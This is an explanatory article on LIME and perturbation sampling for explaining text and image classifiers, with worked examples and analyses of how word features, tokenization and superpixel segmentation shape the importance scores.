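# Perturbation sampling for local explanations of text and image classifiers

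## How a local explanation is made from perturbed inputs

A text or image classifier takes an input and returns a probability for each of a set of classes. Perturbation sampling explains one such output by removing random words from the text, or random regions from the image, recording how the classifier's output changes, and fitting a simple linear model to those records. The linear model's coefficients serve as importance scores for the words or regions. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced the best-known version, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). By January 2025, 21,343 papers had cited the original paper, according to *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025), a survey of LIME's variants.

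A local explanation concerns a single prediction and the classifier's behaviour on inputs close to the one that produced it. A word that matters across a whole dataset may be irrelevant to the text at hand, and vice versa. A model-agnostic explanation method uses only the classifier's inputs and outputs, so the same procedure works on a random forest, a support vector machine or a neural network.

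Someone who can only query a classifier has to explain it by perturbing inputs, since methods that use a network's gradients or internal activations need access to the network. A model-agnostic method is useful even with full access. Many classifiers represent words as embeddings, long lists of numbers that mean nothing to a human reader, so an explanation in terms of the words themselves is easier to use. A team choosing between two models of different types also needs explanations in the same units for both.

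Ribeiro and colleagues illustrated the need for explanations with a support vector machine trained to separate "Christianity" from "Atheism" posts in 20 newsgroups, a standard collection of online discussion messages. The classifier was right on 94% of posts it had not seen in training. Yet a LIME explanation of one of its predictions gave high scores to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words from the message headers that have no connection with either belief. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those posts belonged to "Atheism", so the word predicted the class very well within the collection but was useless outside it.

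To see how much this mattered, Ribeiro and colleagues collected 819 web pages for each class and ran the classifier on them. Its accuracy fell to 57.3%, compared with about 50% for guessing. A second classifier, trained after they deleted many of the words that do not generalise, scored lower on the newsgroups (88.6%) but higher on the web pages (69.0%). Anyone who chose by held-out accuracy would have picked the worse model. The explanation only gave grounds for suspicion, which the word counts and the web pages confirmed.

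They deliberately trained an image classifier with a similar fault, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in front of snow and no husky did. They then showed 27 people ten of its predictions. Before seeing explanations, 10 of the 27 trusted the classifier and 12 named snow as a possible cue. After seeing the explanations, 3 trusted it and 25 named snow.

### The procedure, step by step

LIME starts by dividing the input into d interpretable features, the units that the explanation will score. These are the distinct words of a text or the superpixels of an image, which are groups of similar neighbouring pixels outlined by a segmentation algorithm. LIME keeps or removes each superpixel as a whole. The interpretable features need not match the classifier's internal features, but they limit what an explanation can express. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a model that labels sepia-toned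 images as "retro". No superpixel is responsible for the tint, so superpixel scores cannot convey it.

The next step is to draw n masks. A mask z is a vector of d zeros and ones, where 1 means the feature is kept and 0 means it is removed. In the 2016 paper's scheme, the algorithm randomly picks how many features to draw, with every number equally likely, and then draws that many, with every feature equally likely. Random sampling is necessary for all but the shortest inputs. Twelve distinct words allow 4,096 masks, which a computer could try one by one, but fifty allow about 10¹⁵. The software also puts the original input, whose mask is all ones, first in the sample.

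A classifier accepts texts and images, so LIME has to turn each mask back into one of these. For text, it can delete the missing words. The LIME team's blog post of April 2016, *LIME*, gives the example "I hate this movie", from which the method produces "I hate movie", "I this movie", "I movie" and "I hate". For images, it has to put something in place of the missing superpixels. O'Reilly's *Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations (LIME)*, an introduction by the same team, turns them grey in a photograph of a tree frog. The replacement is whatever takes the place of a removed feature, which may be nothing, a grey patch, or something more elaborate. The replacement and the perturbation distribution, which is the probability distribution the masks are drawn from, together determine which inputs the classifier receives.

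LIME then runs the classifier on all n altered inputs and records the probability of the class being explained. If there are several classes, it fits a separate explanation for each. The running time depends on n and the time per query, not on the size of the training data. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues needed under 3 seconds on a laptop to explain a prediction from a random forest of 1,000 trees with n = 5,000, and around 10 minutes per image for Inception, Google's image network.

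LIME also gives each sample a weight π, which is largest for the original input and falls as more features are removed. The kernel width ν controls how quickly it falls. The weighting makes the explanation local by counting errors on nearby samples more heavily than errors on distant ones. This is useful because a classifier that is too complicated for a linear model to imitate everywhere may still behave almost linearly around one input.

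Now LIME can fit the surrogate, a linear model g that predicts the classifier's output from the mask alone:

g(z) = β₀ + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂ + … + β_d z_d

The coefficient βⱼ is the change in output that the surrogate attributes to the presence of feature j, and β₀, the intercept, is its prediction when every feature is gone. With xᵢ for the input that LIME builds from mask zᵢ, f(xᵢ) for the classifier's output on it and πᵢ for its weight, the fit minimises the weighted squared loss:

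L = Σᵢ πᵢ (f(xᵢ) − g(zᵢ))², with the sum running over the n samples

A surrogate with hundreds of non-zero coefficients would be of little use to a reader, so the paper allows at most K. Finding the best K features exactly would mean comparing every subset of K features, and with 100 words and K = 10 there are about 1.7 × 10¹³ of them. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore use an approximation they call K-LASSO. The lasso is a form of linear regression that penalizes the absolute size of the coefficients, which forces many of them to exactly zero. When the penalty is strong enough, all are zero, and as it relaxes, features enter the model. K-LASSO uses this sequence to choose K features and discards the lasso's coefficients. It then refits the chosen features by ordinary weighted least squares, which removes the shrinkage caused by the penalty.

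In the published software, the lasso path is only one of several options for choosing features, according to the LIME package documentation. By default, LIME uses a stepwise search when the user asks for six features or fewer. Above six, it fits a model to all the features and keeps those with the largest coefficients. LIME then fits the final model by ridge regression, using scikit-learn's *Ridge* routine. The documentation for *Ridge* gives the objective as the squared error plus α times the sum of the squared coefficients. LIME sets α to 1, as shown in a copy of its fitting function, *def explain_instance_with_data()*, in Microsoft's TensorWatch toolkit. The software therefore minimises L + Σⱼ βⱼ². The default number of samples n is 5,000 for text and 1,000 for images.

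Finally, LIME sorts the coefficients by absolute value and reports the largest. For text, it reports at most ten words by default, each with a positive or negative score. For images, the usual display keeps the superpixels with the highest positive coefficients and greys out the rest. In the tree-frog example, this leaves mainly the frog's face.

### A two-word example

Suppose a sentiment classifier is given a review in which only "great" and "fun" can be removed, and it outputs the probability that the review is positive. With two features there are four masks, few enough to try them all. The last column of the table gives the surrogate's output after an unweighted least-squares fit.

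| "great" | "fun" | Classifier's output | Surrogate's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| present | present | 0.90 | 0.8875 |
| removed | present | 0.40 | 0.4125 |
| present | removed | 0.80 | 0.8125 |
| removed | removed | 0.35 | 0.3375 |

Each word is present in half of the rows, and equally often with and without the other word. Because of this balance, a word's least-squares coefficient is the average output with the word minus the average output without it. For "great" this is (0.90 + 0.80)/2 − (0.40 + 0.35)/2 = 0.85 − 0.375 = 0.475. For "fun" it is (0.90 + 0.40)/2 − (0.80 + 0.35)/2 = 0.65 − 0.575 = 0.075. The surrogate must equal the average output, 0.6125, when both words are at their average value of one half, so the intercept is 0.6125 − (0.475 + 0.075)/2 = 0.3375.

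The explanation therefore gives "great" a coefficient of 0.475 and "fun" a coefficient of 0.075. A user would expect removing "great" to lower the probability by about 0.475. The true drop is 0.50 if "fun" is still present and 0.45 if it is not, and the coefficient is the average of the two. *LIME* interprets a real explanation in the same way. A random forest trained on the same two newsgroup classes gave "Atheism" a probability of 0.57, and the explanation gave "Host" a coefficient of 0.14 and "NNTP" a coefficient of 0.12. Removing both words should leave 0.57 − 0.14 − 0.12 = 0.31, and the post reports that the forest's output was close to that.

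Ridge regression with a penalty of 1 would halve both coefficients in the two-word example, to 0.2375 and 0.0375, because four samples are too few to outweigh the penalty. With 5,000 unweighted samples in the same proportions, the same penalty shrinks both coefficients by less than 0.1%, and the coefficient of "great" is 0.4746. Small sample weights bring back some of the shrinkage because they reduce the loss but not the penalty.

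Real runs do not draw the four masks in equal numbers, so repeated runs can give different scores. If a short run never removes both words at once, an unpenalised fit passes exactly through the other three rows and returns 0.50 for "great" and 0.10 for "fun". If the run never removes "fun" alone, the fit returns 0.50 and 0.05, which halves the score for "fun" although the classifier and the review are the same. A narrow kernel can have a similar effect by design. It gives almost no weight to the last row, where both words are removed, so the fit again approaches 0.50 and 0.10.

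These differences arise only because the two words interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on whether the other is present. If the classifier's output were an exact sum of separate word effects, unpenalised least squares would recover the same coefficients from any sufficiently varied set of masks. When words interact, the coefficients converge only as n grows. The values they converge to, with all other settings fixed, are called the limit explanation. For unweighted samples and four equally likely masks, these values are 0.475 and 0.075.

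### Four ways to judge the result

Repeatability is agreement between explanations of the same input when only the random draws differ. Robustness is agreement between explanations of two nearly identical inputs that receive the same prediction. Fidelity is how closely the surrogate reproduces the classifier's outputs on the weighted samples. Correctness, which many authors call faithfulness, is whether the reported features are the ones the classifier relies on.

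The literature does not always distinguish between different kinds of stability. Knab and colleagues use "stability" for an explanation's sensitivity to small changes in the input, the sampling, repeated runs and changes in the underlying model. These sensitivities have different causes and remedies. Taking enough samples makes repeated runs agree, because every run approaches the same limit explanation, but two similar inputs can still have very different limit explanations, however many samples are used.

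Fidelity is the easiest of the four to measure because it needs no further queries to the classifier. The LIME software reports it with every explanation as R², the share of the variation in the classifier's outputs that the surrogate accounts for. In the two-word example, R² is 0.997 because the surrogate misses each output by only 0.0125. A low R² suggests that the classifier is not close to linear even near the input, and Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may then be no faithful linear explanation. A high R² shows only that the surrogate imitates the classifier well on the altered inputs, which can be half-deleted sentences that no one would write.

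Correctness is harder to test because for most classifiers nobody knows the correct explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore tested LIME on models simple enough to inspect. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees on reviews of books and DVDs, limited the models to at most ten words for any one review, and checked how many of those words a ten-word LIME explanation recovered. The average was above 90% for both kinds of model on both datasets. A greedy method that removed the most influential words one at a time did much worse on the decision trees, where removing a single word often doesn't change the prediction. This is good evidence that the procedure can work, but the conditions were favourable. The models used few words and ignored word order, and the experiment drew 15,000 samples per explanation, three times the software's later default for text.

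Ribeiro and colleagues (2016) describe the method as "fairly robust to sampling noise" on the grounds that samples far from the input, which might mislead the fit, get little weight. In the terms defined above, this is a claim about repeatability, not robustness. But when most samples get little weight, the coefficients depend mainly on the few that remain, and estimates from few samples vary more from one draw to the next. Which effect is larger depends on the number of features, the number of samples and the kernel width, so it has to be measured. Later researchers tested the claim by explaining the same input repeatedly, and Knab and colleagues cite seven works in support of their statement that LIME suffers from instability.

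## Text as the presence or absence of words

A text's interpretable features are its distinct words, so a review with 35 distinct words has a mask of 35 entries, however long the review is. A zero in the mask removes every occurrence of a word. In an example from *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2021), "good" appears ten times, so a single zero deletes all ten. The mask covers only words that occur in the document, so if a classifier marks an email as spam because the email lacks a greeting, no coefficient can show that.

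By default, the software splits a text at any character other than a letter, digit or underscore, so the contraction "isn't" becomes two features, "isn" and "t". If the same text contains "don't" and "wasn't", all three contractions share the feature "t", and removing it removes the "t" from each.

### Distinct words and positions

The LIME software has a setting called *bow*, short for "bag of words", which is on by default and produces the behaviour just described. With the setting off, every position in the text becomes a separate feature, so a word can matter the first time it appears and not the second. The software then replaces removed words with "UNKWORDZ", or another string the user chooses, instead of deleting them. The documentation advises turning *bow* off only if the classifier uses word order or if the features are single characters.

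Most neural text classifiers use word order, so the default suits them poorly. DIANNA's *Source code for lime_text*, which wraps LIME for a larger explanation library, turns *bow* off by default. ELI5, a Python library with its own version of LIME, has a similar option for positions but leaves it off.

The sentence "Not good at first, but good by the end" has nine word positions but eight distinct words, because "good" occurs twice. If LIME uses distinct words as features, removing "good" deletes both occurrences and leaves "Not at first, but by the end". If it uses positions as features, it can also replace only the first "good", which gives "Not UNKWORDZ at first, but good by the end".

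Suppose a simple sentiment classifier starts from a score of 0.5. It adds 0.2 for each "good", except that it subtracts 0.2 if "not" comes directly before. The full sentence scores 0.5, since the two effects cancel. Without "not" it scores 0.9, and without "good" it scores 0.5 whether or not "not" is there. If every mask is equally likely and all samples have the same weight, least squares gives these coefficients:

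| Word in the sentence | Distinct words as features | Positions as features |
|---|---|---|
| "not" | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| first "good" | 0.2, shared with the second | 0 |
| second "good" | 0.2, shared with the first | 0.2 |

Using word positions as features improves the explanation by separating the two uses of "good", but the weight of zero for the first one is misleading. The first "good" lowers the score by 0.2 in the original sentence, where "not" is present, but raises it by 0.2 in the half of the samples where "not" is missing. The surrogate averages these two effects, so more samples would only bring the estimate closer to zero.

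Neither version has a feature for the phrase "not good". The coefficient of "not" is negative in both, but it doesn't show which "good" the negation reverses. Masks also leave word order unchanged, so LIME never tests "Good at first, but not good by the end", and the explanation cannot show whether moving "not" would change the score.

Using positions also increases the number of features, and according to ELI5's documentation, position-dependent or character-based explanations may need more than the default 5,000 samples. ELI5 partly addresses negation by including pairs of adjacent words in its default surrogate, so "not good" can have its own coefficient.

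### What the classifier receives

The mask records whether each word is present or absent, but few classifiers take their input in that form. Many older classifiers and some current ones use TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), which gives each word a number that is high if the word is frequent in the document and rare in the collection. For example, Zia and Malik (2026) applied LIME in *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* to logistic regressions that used TF-IDF vectors to detect hate speech in Urdu, Arabic, Hebrew and Persian.

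For a word j that occurs mⱼ times in the document, the version that Mardaoui and Garreau analyse is

φⱼ = mⱼvⱼ / √(Σₖ mₖ²vₖ²), with vⱼ = log((N + 1)/(Nⱼ + 1)) + 1

where N is the number of documents in the collection and Nⱼ is the number that contain the word. The square root scales the whole vector to length 1, so the value of each word depends on all the others. Take a text of four words with equal values of mv. Each has a TF-IDF value of 1/√4 = 0.5. Delete two of them, and the other two rise to 1/√2 ≈ 0.71, although nobody has touched them. A linear model on these values is therefore not linear in the mask, and LIME's surrogate can only approximate it.

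LIME removes whole words, but transformers, the neural networks behind most current language models, take tokens as input, and these are often pieces of words. If a tokenizer splits "unwatchable" into "un", "watch" and "able", LIME removes all three tokens at once and gives them a single score.

Some packages use tokens as features. ferret, a library of explanation methods for transformers, runs LIME on the network's token IDs instead of words. SHAP, a package that computes importance scores with methods from game theory, has a text masker that also works on tokens. It replaces removed tokens with the tokenizer's mask token, or with "…" if there is none, and can merge consecutive masks into one. Token features match the classifier's input, but they're harder to interpret than words. Removing "un" from "unwatchable" leaves a word with the opposite meaning, and few readers would know how to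 interpret a score for "able".

### The limit explanation for simple text classifiers

Given these mismatches, LIME may not properly explain even a very simple text classifier. Mardaoui and Garreau settled this for several kinds of classifier by calculating the limit explanation. They analysed the default text implementation as of October 2020, leaving out feature selection and the small effect of the ridge penalty.

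Mardaoui and Garreau first proved that a limit explanation exists for any classifier with bounded output. Their theorem also gives a number of samples sufficient to approximate this limit, but the number is far too large to be practical. It grows with d⁹ and e^(10/ν²), where d is the number of distinct words and ν is the kernel width. For 30 distinct words and the default width, 0.25 in their notation, it exceeds 10⁸⁰. They suspect that the dependence on d is much too pessimistic, and their experiments support this. In 100 runs with the default 5,000 samples, the coefficients fell close to the calculated limits.

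With a wide kernel and many distinct words, the limit has a simple approximate form:

βⱼ ≈ 3 × (average output when word j is kept − the same average taken over all words)

A word scores highly if the classifier's output is higher for samples that keep that word than for samples that keep a typical word.

The simplest case is a classifier that outputs 1 if a certain word is present and 0 if not. The average output is 1 in samples that keep that word and 2/3 in samples that keep some other word. The second average is above one half because LIME picks the number of deletions at random, so a sample that keeps one word has probably lost few of the others. The certain word's coefficient is 3 × (1 − 2/3) = 1, and every other word's is 0. This result is exact at any kernel width because the output is already a linear function of the mask.

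Next, suppose the classifier outputs 1 only if p particular words are all present. In samples that keep one of them, the chance that all p survive is 2/(p + 1). In samples that keep an unrelated word, it is 2/(p + 2). Each required word therefore scores higher than the unrelated words by about 6/((p + 1)(p + 2)), while the unrelated words stay near zero:

| Words required | Chance all survive, given one of them is kept | Chance all survive, given an unrelated word is kept | Coefficient of each required word |
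|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2/3 | 1 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 2/5 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 1/3 | 2/7 | 0.14 |

LIME identifies the right words in every row, which is what Mardaoui and Garreau set out to check, but its coefficients can understate a word's effect. When a classifier requires three words, removing any one of them lowers the output from 1 to 0, yet each has a coefficient of only 0.3. The coefficients shrink as the classifier requires more words in combination, which makes them harder to distinguish from sampling noise.

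The limit explanation of a sum of classifiers is the sum of their limit explanations, so these results also cover decision trees that test for words. One of Mardaoui and Garreau's example trees outputs 1 if a review contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything". This tree equals a one-word detector for "food", plus a two-word detector for "about" and "everything", minus a three-word detector that corrects for double counting. With a wide kernel and a long review, "food" gets a weight of about 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, and "about" and "everything" each get about 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. Mardaoui and Garreau found the same ranking in runs on a Yelp review with 35 distinct words, and they note that words near the root of the tree get more weight.

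That seems a fair summary of the tree. But in a review that contains all three words, deleting "food" alone changes nothing, because the other two still produce an output of 1. The coefficient of 0.7 comes from samples that also lack "about" or "everything". It therefore does not predict the effect of deleting only "food" from the review, although reading coefficients that way worked well in the newsgroup example with "Host" and "NNTP".

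For a linear model on TF-IDF values, the limit coefficient is about 1.36 times the model's own coefficient times the word's TF-IDF value. The factor of 1.36 would be exactly 1 without the rescaling described above. When LIME keeps a word, it deletes on average about a third of the rest of the text, measured by squared TF-IDF values, which multiplies the word's value by about 1/√(2/3) ≈ 1.22. When it keeps the word and one other, it deletes about a quarter, and the multiplier is about 1.15. Putting both multipliers into the approximate formula gives 3 × (1.22 − 2/3 × 1.15) ≈ 1.36.

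The factor is nearly the same for every word, so it does not change the ranking. The derivation assumes that no single word dominates the TF-IDF vector and that the kernel is very wide. The prediction also matched runs at the default width on a document with 29 distinct words, but the wide-kernel assumption is not safe in general, because changing the width can even reverse a coefficient's sign. The result holds for a linear score. Logistic regression turns that score into a probability with an S-shaped curve, so the factor carries over only where the curve is nearly straight.

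### A classifier with attention

Detectors and linear models ignore word order and have few interactions. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2024) extended the analysis to a small model related to the transformer. This classifier has one attention layer with several heads that work in parallel. Each head gives every token a positive weight and uses these weights to average the tokens' value vectors. A linear layer then turns each head's average into a number, and the mean of these numbers determines whether the classifier labels a review as positive.

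Some researchers read the attention weights themselves as an explanation. Lopardo and colleagues wanted to know how LIME's coefficients relate to them. In their version of LIME, removing a word means replacing it with the unknown-word token, which transformers use for text outside their vocabulary. For a single head and a word that occurs once, their result comes down to

βⱼ ≈ 1.5 × (aⱼuⱼ − a₀u₀)

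Here aⱼ is the attention weight of word j, and uⱼ is what its value vector contributes after the final layer. The same quantities for the unknown-word token at that position are a₀ and u₀, with a₀ calculated as if the whole text consisted of such tokens. If a word has attention weight 0.04 and contribution −3, and the unknown-word token has 0.02 and 0.5, the coefficient is 1.5 × (−0.12 − 0.01) ≈ −0.2.

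The formula explains why attention weights and LIME can disagree. An attention weight is always positive, so it cannot show that a word counts against a prediction. In one of the paper's examples, every method gave "questionable" a high score, but only LIME and one gradient-based method marked its effect as negative. A word can also have a large attention weight but no influence if the final layer cancels its value vector. Lopardo and colleagues consider it an advantage of LIME that its coefficient takes the final layer into account.

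A word's coefficient also measures its contribution relative to that of the token that replaces it. If the unknown-word token contributes as much as the word does, LIME gives the word a score near zero, even if the word strongly affects the output. Lopardo and colleagues conclude that the replacement token needs to be chosen carefully.

The proof requires a long text in which no token repeats, and it treats words and tokens as the same thing. Lopardo and colleagues expect the result to hold under moderate repetition but fail if many tokens are identical. It agreed well with five LIME runs on a review of 99 tokens and 71 distinct words. A bigger limitation is that the proof covers only one layer, while a real transformer has many, and the approximation errors could accumulate across them. Lopardo and colleagues also leave open how removing whole words interacts with a tokenizer that splits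 them.

### Phrases and sentences

Grouping words can solve the problem with negation that affected both single words and positions. If "not good" in the earlier sentence becomes one feature, LIME keeps or removes the whole phrase, and the interaction between the two words no longer appears in the samples. The toy classifier's output is then the exact sum of −0.2 for "not good" and 0.2 for the later "good", so the surrogate fits it perfectly and the coefficients match the effect of each deletion.

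Sentences are a natural unit for long documents. For a report with 300 distinct words and 30 sentences, LIME's default setting provides about 17 samples per word but about 167 per sentence. The detector results also support using sentences. If a classifier needs three words together and all three are in one sentence, that sentence gets a coefficient of about 1, whereas the separate words would get 0.3 each. If the words are in three different sentences, the coefficients are diluted again.

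Grouping words into larger units, such as sentences, makes the explanation coarser. A high score for a 25-word sentence does not show which of its words mattered, and the user has to choose the groups before knowing which words interact. The standard LIME software allows such grouping because it accepts a user's own function for splitting the text. If that function returns sentences, each distinct sentence becomes a feature.

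Several published methods use units larger than single words or take linguistic structure into account. *LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) lists PR-LIME, XPROB and MExGen as extensions that improve phrase coherence, stability or applicability to models that generate text. It also describes SyntaxShap, which uses a sentence's grammar to restrict which groups of words it tests together. According to Mihaila and colleagues, phrase-level and grammar-based methods help in particular settings but usually need extra linguistic resources, such as a parser. Most still delete or mask text, so they can produce fragments like "movie bad" from "The movie was bad". LIME-LLM instead uses a language model to fill the gaps.

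Their experiments do not show how much larger units help, because they compare the method with LIME, SHAP, a gradient-based method and a paraphrasing-based method, but not with any of the phrase-based extensions. The argument for phrases here is therefore based on the structure of the surrogate, where grouping helps when interacting words end up in the same unit.

The surrogate can fit a classifier's probability directly, but a summariser or chatbot returns words, so the user has to choose how to turn each output into a number. One option is to measure how probable the model's original answer remains after part of the input is removed. The coefficients then estimate how each part of the input affects that number, and a different measure can give the same input sentence a different score.

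## Images as groups of pixels

Images have no units like words, so LIME must divide an image into regions before drawing a mask. It does not use single pixels, because removing one hardly ever changes a classifier's output. Pihlgren and Främling (2024) point out in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality* that the information in an image generally lies in the relationships between many pixels. Removing thousands of random pixels at once would not help much either, because every sample would show the same photograph under a different pattern of speckles, and the outputs would provide little information about any particular part of it.

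The regression would also fail. The image network Inception V3 takes inputs of 299 × 299 pixels, which would make 89,401 features if each pixel were one, and LIME draws only 1,000 samples by default. A linear model with that many coefficients can match 1,000 outputs exactly in infinitely many ways, so the samples cannot determine which coefficients are right. Superpixels make the regression manageable by reducing the number of features. *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) reports an average of about 60 superpixels per image for photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. *XAI-CLIP* (2026), which explains the output of medical imaging models, reduces a scan of 512 × 512 pixels to about 150 regions and draws 200 to 500 samples.

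### How the algorithms form superpixels

LIME's default algorithm for grouping pixels is quickshift. It treats each pixel as a point with five coordinates, three for colour and two for position, so two pixels are close if they have similar colours and lie near each other in the image. Quickshift estimates the density of points around each pixel, which is high inside an evenly coloured patch and low along its edges. It then links each pixel to the nearest pixel of higher density. These links lead to density peaks, and all the pixels whose links lead to the same peak form one superpixel.

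Two settings affect how many superpixels quickshift produces, but the user cannot specify the number directly. The kernel size, which is unrelated to LIME's kernel width, controls how broadly the algorithm averages when it estimates density. A larger value smooths away minor peaks and leaves fewer superpixels. The maximum distance limits the length of a link, and a larger value also produces fewer, bigger superpixels. Even with both settings fixed, the number varies from image to image.

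SLIC (Simple Linear Iterative Clustering) uses the same five coordinates but lets the user choose the approximate number of superpixels, k. It places k centres on a regular grid, S = √(N/k) pixels apart, where N is the number of pixels in the image. It shifts each centre slightly so that none starts on an edge. Then it assigns every pixel to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average colour and position of its pixels, and repeats both steps until the centres settle. Each centre competes only for pixels in a surrounding window of 2S × 2S, which keeps the algorithm fast. Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*, give the distance between a pixel and a centre as

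D = √(d_c² + (d_s/S)² m²)

where d_c is the difference in colour, d_s is the distance in the image and m is a compactness setting.

For example, an image of 300 × 300 pixels with k = 100 has S = 30. One pixel lies 15 pixels from centre A, with a colour difference of 12, and 24 pixels from centre B, with a colour difference of 2. If m = 10, the pixel's combined distance is 13 from A and about 8.2 from B, so it joins B, which has nearly the same colour. If m = 40, the distances are about 23 and 32, so it joins A, which is nearer in the image. Raising m therefore makes the regions more compact and more similar in size, but they follow colour boundaries less closely.

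Felzenszwalb's algorithm (Felzenszwalb and Huttenlocher, 2004) starts with every pixel as its own region. It compares neighbouring pixels and merges two regions if the difference across their border is small relative to the variation inside them. A scale setting controls how easily regions merge, and a minimum size setting forces smaller regions to merge with a neighbour. Neither setting fixes the number of regions. Region sizes can also vary widely, so a clear sky may become one region while the tree in front of it becomes dozens.

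Compact watershed first measures how sharply the brightness changes at each point. It treats the result as a landscape in which edges are ridges, and floods it from a set of markers. Where the water from two markers meets, the algorithm draws a border. The "compact" version also uses each pixel's distance from the marker, which keeps the regions more even in size and shape. The number of markers sets the number of regions, and a compactness parameter controls how regular they are.

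None of these algorithms consults the classifier. They find borders from colour, brightness and position, and LIME then scores whatever regions they produce.

### How borders change the scores

Garreau and Mardaoui, who had earlier calculated LIME's limit explanation for text, did the same for images. They considered a detector that outputs 1 if all the pixels of a certain shape are bright and 0 otherwise. The shape might be a handwritten digit on a black background. LIME for images decides whether to keep each superpixel by an independent coin flip, and in this example it turns the removed superpixels black. With a wide kernel, the limit coefficient of superpixel j is

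βⱼ ≈ 2 × (average output when superpixel j is kept − average output over all samples)

If the shape touches p superpixels, the detector outputs 1 only when a sample keeps all p, which happens in 1/2^p of the samples. Among samples that keep a given one of these superpixels, 1/2^(p−1) also keep the other p − 1. The coefficient of each is therefore 2 × (1/2^(p−1) − 1/2^p) = 1/2^(p−1). For a superpixel that the shape does not touch, the detector's average output is 1/2^p both over all samples and over those that keep the superpixel, so the coefficient is 0.

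| Superpixels that the shape touches | Coefficient of each | Sum of their coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.0625 | 0.31 |

Garreau and Mardaoui checked the formula on an image from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The coefficients from five runs, each with 1,000 samples, agreed with the formula.

The amount of the shape inside a superpixel makes no difference. Suppose two superpixels contain almost the whole shape and a third contains a single pixel at its tip. Each of the three gets 0.25, because removing that one pixel switches the detector off, just as removing half the shape does. If the border were one pixel further out, the third superpixel would get 0 and the other two would get 0.5 each.

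Segmentation can also reverse a ranking. As with text, the explanation of a sum of classifiers is the sum of their explanations, so the formula extends to a classifier that looks for two things. Suppose it outputs 0.6 for a complete dog's face plus 0.4 for a complete collar. If the face and the collar each fit in one superpixel, the face gets 0.6 and the collar 0.4. If the segmentation cuts the face into three parts, each part gets 0.15, and the collar ranks first. Adding up the parts of the face gives 0.45, which restores the original order. But with four parts, the sum is only 0.3, so the collar would still rank first.

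The borders of superpixels affect their coefficients even if the classifier has no interactions between pixels. If the classifier is linear and hidden superpixels are replaced with black, a superpixel's coefficient is the sum of its pixels' contributions to the output. Large superpixels can therefore score highly because they contain many pixels. A background region of 10,000 pixels that contribute 0.00002 each gets a coefficient of 0.2, while a face of 1,000 pixels that contribute 0.0001 each gets 0.1.

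### Comparisons on real classifiers

In 2019, Schallner and colleagues tested four segmentation algorithms on microscope images of blood cells. They trained a neural network, ResNet-50, to recognise cells infected with malaria, and it classified 96.4% of the test images correctly. They then chose 100 images of infected cells, each with a single visible sign of infection, and marked the relevant area by hand. For the 85 images the network classified correctly, they compared this area with the highest-scoring superpixel. They used the Jaccard coefficient, which is the area two regions share divided by the total area they cover together, so a perfect match scores 1.

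| Segmentation | Mean overlap with the marked area | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Quickshift, default settings | 0.52 | 0.21 |
| Felzenszwalb | 0.86 | 0.18 |
| Quickshift, tuned | 0.89 | 0.06 |
| SLIC | 0.96 | 0.01 |
| Compact watershed | 0.98 | 0.01 |

The choice of segmentation clearly changed which part of the cell LIME highlighted. The ranking of the algorithms is less certain, because Schallner and colleagues tuned the settings to maximise the same overlap they reported. Tuning alone raised quickshift from 0.52 to 0.89, so most of its poor result came from unsuitable defaults. An overlap of 0.98 between a hand-marked area and an automatically drawn region is surprisingly high, and the paper gives few details of the calculation. The overlap measures agreement with a person's view of the infection, not with what the network used. Schallner and colleagues caution that compact watershed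 might do worse on images with large, uneven features, and that Felzenszwalb's algorithm could be better for these.

Pihlgren and Främling asked how much segmentation matters compared with the other steps. They combined different segmentations, sampling schemes and formulas for the importance scores into more than 300 procedures, and tested them on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with three older image networks. To judge an explanation, they blanked out the image in ten steps, once starting with the least important pixels and once starting with the most important. If an explanation is good, the predicted class's probability stays high in the first case and falls quickly in the second, so they rated each explanation by the difference between the two average probabilities.

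With LIME's formula, replacing a 7 × 7 grid with about 49 SLIC superpixels raised this score from 15.0 to 17.4 percentage points. Changing the formula mattered less, since four formulas, including LIME's and SHAP's, scored between 17.1 and 18.0 with SLIC superpixels. Pihlgren and Främling also softened the borders by letting each removed region fade out towards its edge. A pixel near a border then received a blend of the neighbouring regions' scores, which brought LIME to 18.2. These gains are modest and averaged over good and bad sampling schemes, and the test relies on blanked-out images, but they suggest that a comparison between two explanation methods means little if the methods also use different regions.

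### Text boxes and grids for documents

Superpixel algorithms are especially unsuited to scanned documents, where the meaningful parts are blocks of text on a plain page. Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026), in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, compared quickshift and SLIC with regions based on the page layout. They trained a ResNet-50 to classify documents from RVL-CDIP, a collection of 400,000 scans in 16 classes. They then explained its classifications of invoices, budgets and forms, which look alike and which the network often confused.

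One set of regions consisted of the boxes that text-recognition software drew around pieces of text. Another was a plain grid that ignored the text. A third kept the text boxes whole and divided the rest of the page into grid cells. To measure repeatability, they ran LIME several times on the same page and calculated the rank correlation between the runs' scores, which is 1 if two runs put the regions in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

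Two further tests measured the classifier's response. The insertion test starts with a blacked-out page and restores regions from most to least important, so a high score means that the predicted class's probability rises early. The deletion test removes regions in the same order, and a low score is better.

| Regions | Repeatability | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.43 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
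| SLIC | 0.79 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| Text boxes only | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| 4 × 4 grid only | 0.98 | 0.59 | 0.13 |
| Text boxes and one background region | 0.88 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
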